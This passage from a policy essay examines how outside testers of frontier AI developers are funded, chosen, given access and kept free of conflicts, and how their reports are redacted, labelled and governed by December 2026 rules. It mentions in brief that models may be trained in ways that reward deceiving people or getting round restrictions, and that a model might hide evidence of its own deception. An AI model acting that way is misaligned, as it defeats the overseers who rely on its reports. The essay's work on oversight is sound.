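These donors are not clients and have no editorial control. But Transluce is now assessing OpenAI after receiving almost a third of one year's revenue from people who worked for one of OpenAI's main rivals. A reader might suspect it of being too hard on OpenAI or too easy on AI companies in general. The policy at least discloses the figures, which few of the testing firms in earlier sections do.

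Two proposals would keep testers from depending on any one developer for income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

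Neither would improve disclosure much if developers still chose their testers. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a system in which clients no longer chose or paid them. An independent clearinghouse could take over choosing and paying testers more easily than a fund that developers set up through their own industry body.

### Conflicts of interest that a checklist can miss

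Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He illustrates this with a hypothetical company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, starts an evaluation firm and accepts a job offer from the company while evaluating it. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch these conflicts.

One question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". This leaves out people who recently left the developer or consulted for it, and people who hope to join it. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

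Bak-Coleman gives real examples. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic recorded no simultaneous employment, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. One contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not show this. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI.

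He gives no evidence that these ties changed a result. His source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR had disclosed them even though no question on the checklist covered them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts is also broad enough to cover a job offer or a sister's shares. Still, a tester under time pressure is more likely to remember a conflict when a form has a question about it, and adding the questions would take almost no effort.

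AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its tester, but if a competitor of the developer owns part of the tester, it only requires disclosure. This matters for Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake could make a tester harsher, which may worry readers less than leniency, but it could also give the rival access to the developer's confidential information.

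Brundage and colleagues would go beyond disclosure and require cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. OpenAI also includes cool-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. The length of these periods matters because the field is so young. In December 2026, a 48-month ban on evaluating a former employer would exclude anyone who had worked there at any time since December 2022, before GPT-4 was released.

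Such a ban can make the evidence worse if it removes the best testers. Suppose it raises the probability of disclosure from 0.7 to 0.95, but the remaining testers detect a flaw with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the flaw is in scope, the chance that readers learn of it falls from 0.35 to about 0.29. Disclosing past jobs does not remove these testers, and it helps readers estimate r, though it does not make a tester more honest.

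### Who writes the safety claims

At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Under both OpenAI's and Apollo's principles, an outsider could do the grading, but the developer could still write the claims that the outsider checks.

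Testers can check a precise claim such as "our monitors cover every internal deployment", but not a vague one such as "our model is safe". Precise claims also give the developer a new way to narrow the scope of the test. Suppose a developer claims that its model, used only through text, gives novices little help with making one known virus. A tester could honestly confirm this without examining images, other viruses or people with some training.

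Under OpenAI's principles, assessors could do more than confirm a claim. Constantin quotes OpenAI's hope that they will "identify risks we may have missed". The first of the four areas for assessment is OpenAI's safety cases, from training to public release. Several assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or attempts to get round restrictions. OpenAI also wants outsiders to try to break its safeguards against biological misuse and cyberattacks, and to test how its agents behave around access controls under realistic conditions.

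This broad list describes what OpenAI would like many evaluators to assess between them. It does not give any one evaluator a right to examine everything on it, as Apollo found when it argued with OpenAI over the scope of its pilot.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more control. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of checking the company's, and change the audit's scope if they found something unexpected. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the company as a whole, including models it never releases.

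This proposal would improve the scope of testing more than any of the others. Having a regulator approve the scope, as in bank testing, is an alternative that depends less on the auditor's willingness to argue with a client.

### Access and the risk of leaks

Testers differ in the access they want. In its letter, the Forum asks for the same systems, data (except customers' data) and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, plus private conversations with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which some of the same people helped to write, instead proposes that access increase with the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to provide.

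OpenAI wants testers of its safeguards to have "grey box" access, which in security testing means partial knowledge of how a system works. This may be enough to find a jailbreak, but it would not be enough to establish whether training rewarded deception, which would require training records. Transluce says its own access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's.

More access can let testers examine more of a system and find more of its problems. It can also reduce false alarms, because a tester who understands a system is less likely to overestimate what it can do. But each person who sees a company's secrets is another person a thief could target or bribe.

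In its letter, the Forum wants developers to host several organisations with different expertise, which would raise both the risk of a leak and the chance of finding flaws. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something serious in a year and a 30 per cent chance of finding a given flaw. If they work independently, five of them have about a 5 per cent chance of a leak and an 83 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The 83 per cent is too optimistic, because different testers tend to find the same easy flaws. Whether adding testers is worthwhile depends on how much harm the leak and the flaw would each do.

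Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This is a convincing answer because it removes the need for copies outside the building. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That seems riskier, because the auditor may never learn of an incident the summary leaves out, and a developer's own model would be a poor choice to summarise evidence about whether that model deceives people.

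Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the need for access to produce results that others can use. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system under test, the tools and software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. An expert could use these details to estimate how likely the assessment was to detect a problem. The Forum's letter adds the terms of the evaluation, which readers need to judge scope and disclosure.

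### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes labels for how much confidence an audit can support, called AI Assurance Levels.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for leading AI systems.
- AAL-2 relies less on the company's word, uses more non-public information and examines risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
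- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

When METR tested GPT-5, it had to take some of OpenAI's answers on trust. This shows why the levels matter, since a company that deliberately misled its auditor could pass a careful audit at the lower ones.

Labels would stop readers from treating a weak test like a strong one, though they would not improve the tests themselves. A reader might start from even odds of a flaw and think the developer was equally likely to have ordered the weak or the strong test from the earlier table. A clean report would then leave the probability of a flaw at about 0.30. With a reliable label showing which test was used, the probability would be 0.42 for the weak test or 0.13 for the strong one.

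Someone has to check that testers give themselves the right label. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. If it only read finished reports, it couldn't see what a tester missed, just as the reviewers of CHECK reports can't. It would detect more if it repeated some of the work.

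They also want audit results to expire. A company may change a model within days, so a report should state the conditions under which its conclusion holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met. This would stop a developer from relying on an old clean report for a product that has changed.

### Redactions and delays

Every side accepts some delay or redaction. The Forum's letter would allow only time-limited redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The tester would keep full editorial control.

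OpenAI wants time to fix a problem before a tester publishes it, and the right to request redactions. Security researchers also allow a delay. OpenAI's protocols refer to "responsible disclosure periods", which suggests that a tester would not have to wait indefinitely for a fix.

The larger disagreement is over what justifies a redaction. In Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this covers far more than the letter's list. Apollo secured better protection for its conclusions, since OpenAI may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

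The proposals differ less on what the company's own overseers should see. The letter calls for prompt, unfiltered communication with the board, and *Frontier AI Auditing* would give directors, executives and sometimes regulators the full report. This raises r for people who can order a repair, even if the public version contains little.

The letter also asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them or cutting off their funding. This protection is useful but hard to enforce against a developer that simply chooses a friendlier tester the next year. Bak-Coleman similarly complains that AEF-1 can't address the promise of future access. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

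### Researchers whom nobody hired

Outside researchers can avoid a client's control by testing a product without a contract. They choose the scope and sign no redaction clause, but they may break the company's terms of use or the law. The appeal court in the Uber case did not decide whether a bounty programme's terms can authorise access in advance, so even researchers who follow such terms may face some legal risk.

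A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not face a lawsuit, prosecution or loss of their account for testing in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create targeted safe harbours for auditors and independent researchers. These would protect only testers who follow established best practice, to avoid excusing careless work.

A safe harbour would improve scope and disclosure more than detection, since an uninvited researcher normally sees only the public product. Suppose such researchers can reach half of all serious flaws, find 40 per cent of those and publish everything, so that they reveal a given flaw with probability 0.2. If the weak test from the earlier table gives a clean report and independent researchers also report nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 0.42 to about 0.37, assuming the two searches are independent.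 The gain is modest, but it requires no access to the developer's secrets. Researchers protected by a safe harbour still could not find flaws in a model that the company uses only internally.

### Liability and insurance

Testers would have a reason to work harder if they had to pay for harm that followed a negligent report. This would mainly improve the detection of flaws, and would matter most where the client suffers the loss and can sue. It would help other people less if they had no right to sue a tester they hadn't hired.

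Liability can also encourage testers to say less. A firm that fears a lawsuit may promise only to run a fixed list of checks, so that nobody can later accuse it of missing something else. Liability is a weak threat to a small non-profit, which could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, though a much smaller claim might force it to close. If the developer refused to let the tester examine the relevant system, suing the tester would punish the wrong party.

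An insurer has a more direct interest in accurate test results, because it pays when something goes wrong. If the insurer chose the tester and set the scope before agreeing to cover a developer, the developer would lose much of its influence over who tests and what they test. The developer might still withhold access, but the insurer could then charge more or refuse cover.

The insurer has a financial interest in preventing losses only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million, a disaster would cost society $10 billion, and a thorough test followed by repairs would cut its probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The test would be worth $50 million to society but only $500,000 to the insurer. Insurers would therefore be better at commissioning tests for ordinary business losses than for catastrophes. They would also have no particular reason to publish the results,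 so r would rise for the insurer but perhaps for nobody else.

None of this can work until insurers and developers know whether ordinary policies cover harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks. They also want governments to require leading developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from that requirement. One of the two also sits on METR's board, according to Bak-Coleman.

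### Small testers and large firms

Accreditation, secure offices, insurance and long disclosure forms all cost money. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while a widely used conflict-of-interest policy for medical journals is about one. A large consulting firm can hire people to handle the paperwork, but a group of five specialists in biological weapons may not be able to. If the specialists leave the market, testers could detect fewer problems even though every remaining firm meets the standard.

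*Frontier AI Auditing* would let firms form consortia or subcontract, so that small specialist groups could contribute without building a whole audit company. This is sensible as long as those groups can report their findings in their own words. Otherwise the larger firm could soften the findings to protect its relationship with the client.

Other rules favour small non-profits, as expensive accreditation favours large firms. The Forum's members stand to gain from its proposed ban on other significant business with developers, which would probably exclude Accenture and leave more work for organisations like them. The ban is still a good rule, for the same reasons as limits on financial auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit.

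The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Any scheme that rewards companies for obtaining a certificate carries this risk. Some buyers of penetration tests already wanted "a tick in the box", and an AI developer could use a clean report from an accredited auditor to resist further questions.

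### Laws and pledges in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards making outside testing a formal expectation. Developers can use its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not spell out what that means in practice, so a developer and a tester could both cite it in a dispute over training records.

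The EU's AI Office also held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on. A workshop report creates no duties by itself, but a clear definition of independence would be valuable, because without one a company can choose a friendly tester and say it has met the expectation.

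In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge. Anthropic, which signed it, says companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weak promise, since a short pilot with narrow access would seem to qualify. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's embedded assessments plausibly satisfy the Accord, even though they fall short of Altman's pledge. Developers' joint position commits them to even less, since the Frontier Model Forum says its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate".

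Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs government agencies, but developers take part voluntarily. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), agencies build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model passes the threshold, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

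This brings in a tester that the developer neither chose nor paid, which should help with disclosure to the government. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not trigger the process.

The order also lets the director of the National Security Agency set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that no outsider could catch a mistake. It wants the Department of Defense to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, but the extra assessment would take time.

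Under this proposal, federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when they clear cloud services under FedRAMP. Michel complained that companies could choose and pay their own FedRAMP assessor. The proposal has an advantage here because the Department of Defense would designate the research centres. The assessors could improve detection by finding errors in the benchmark, but they would do little for public disclosure because the public still couldn't inspect a classified test.
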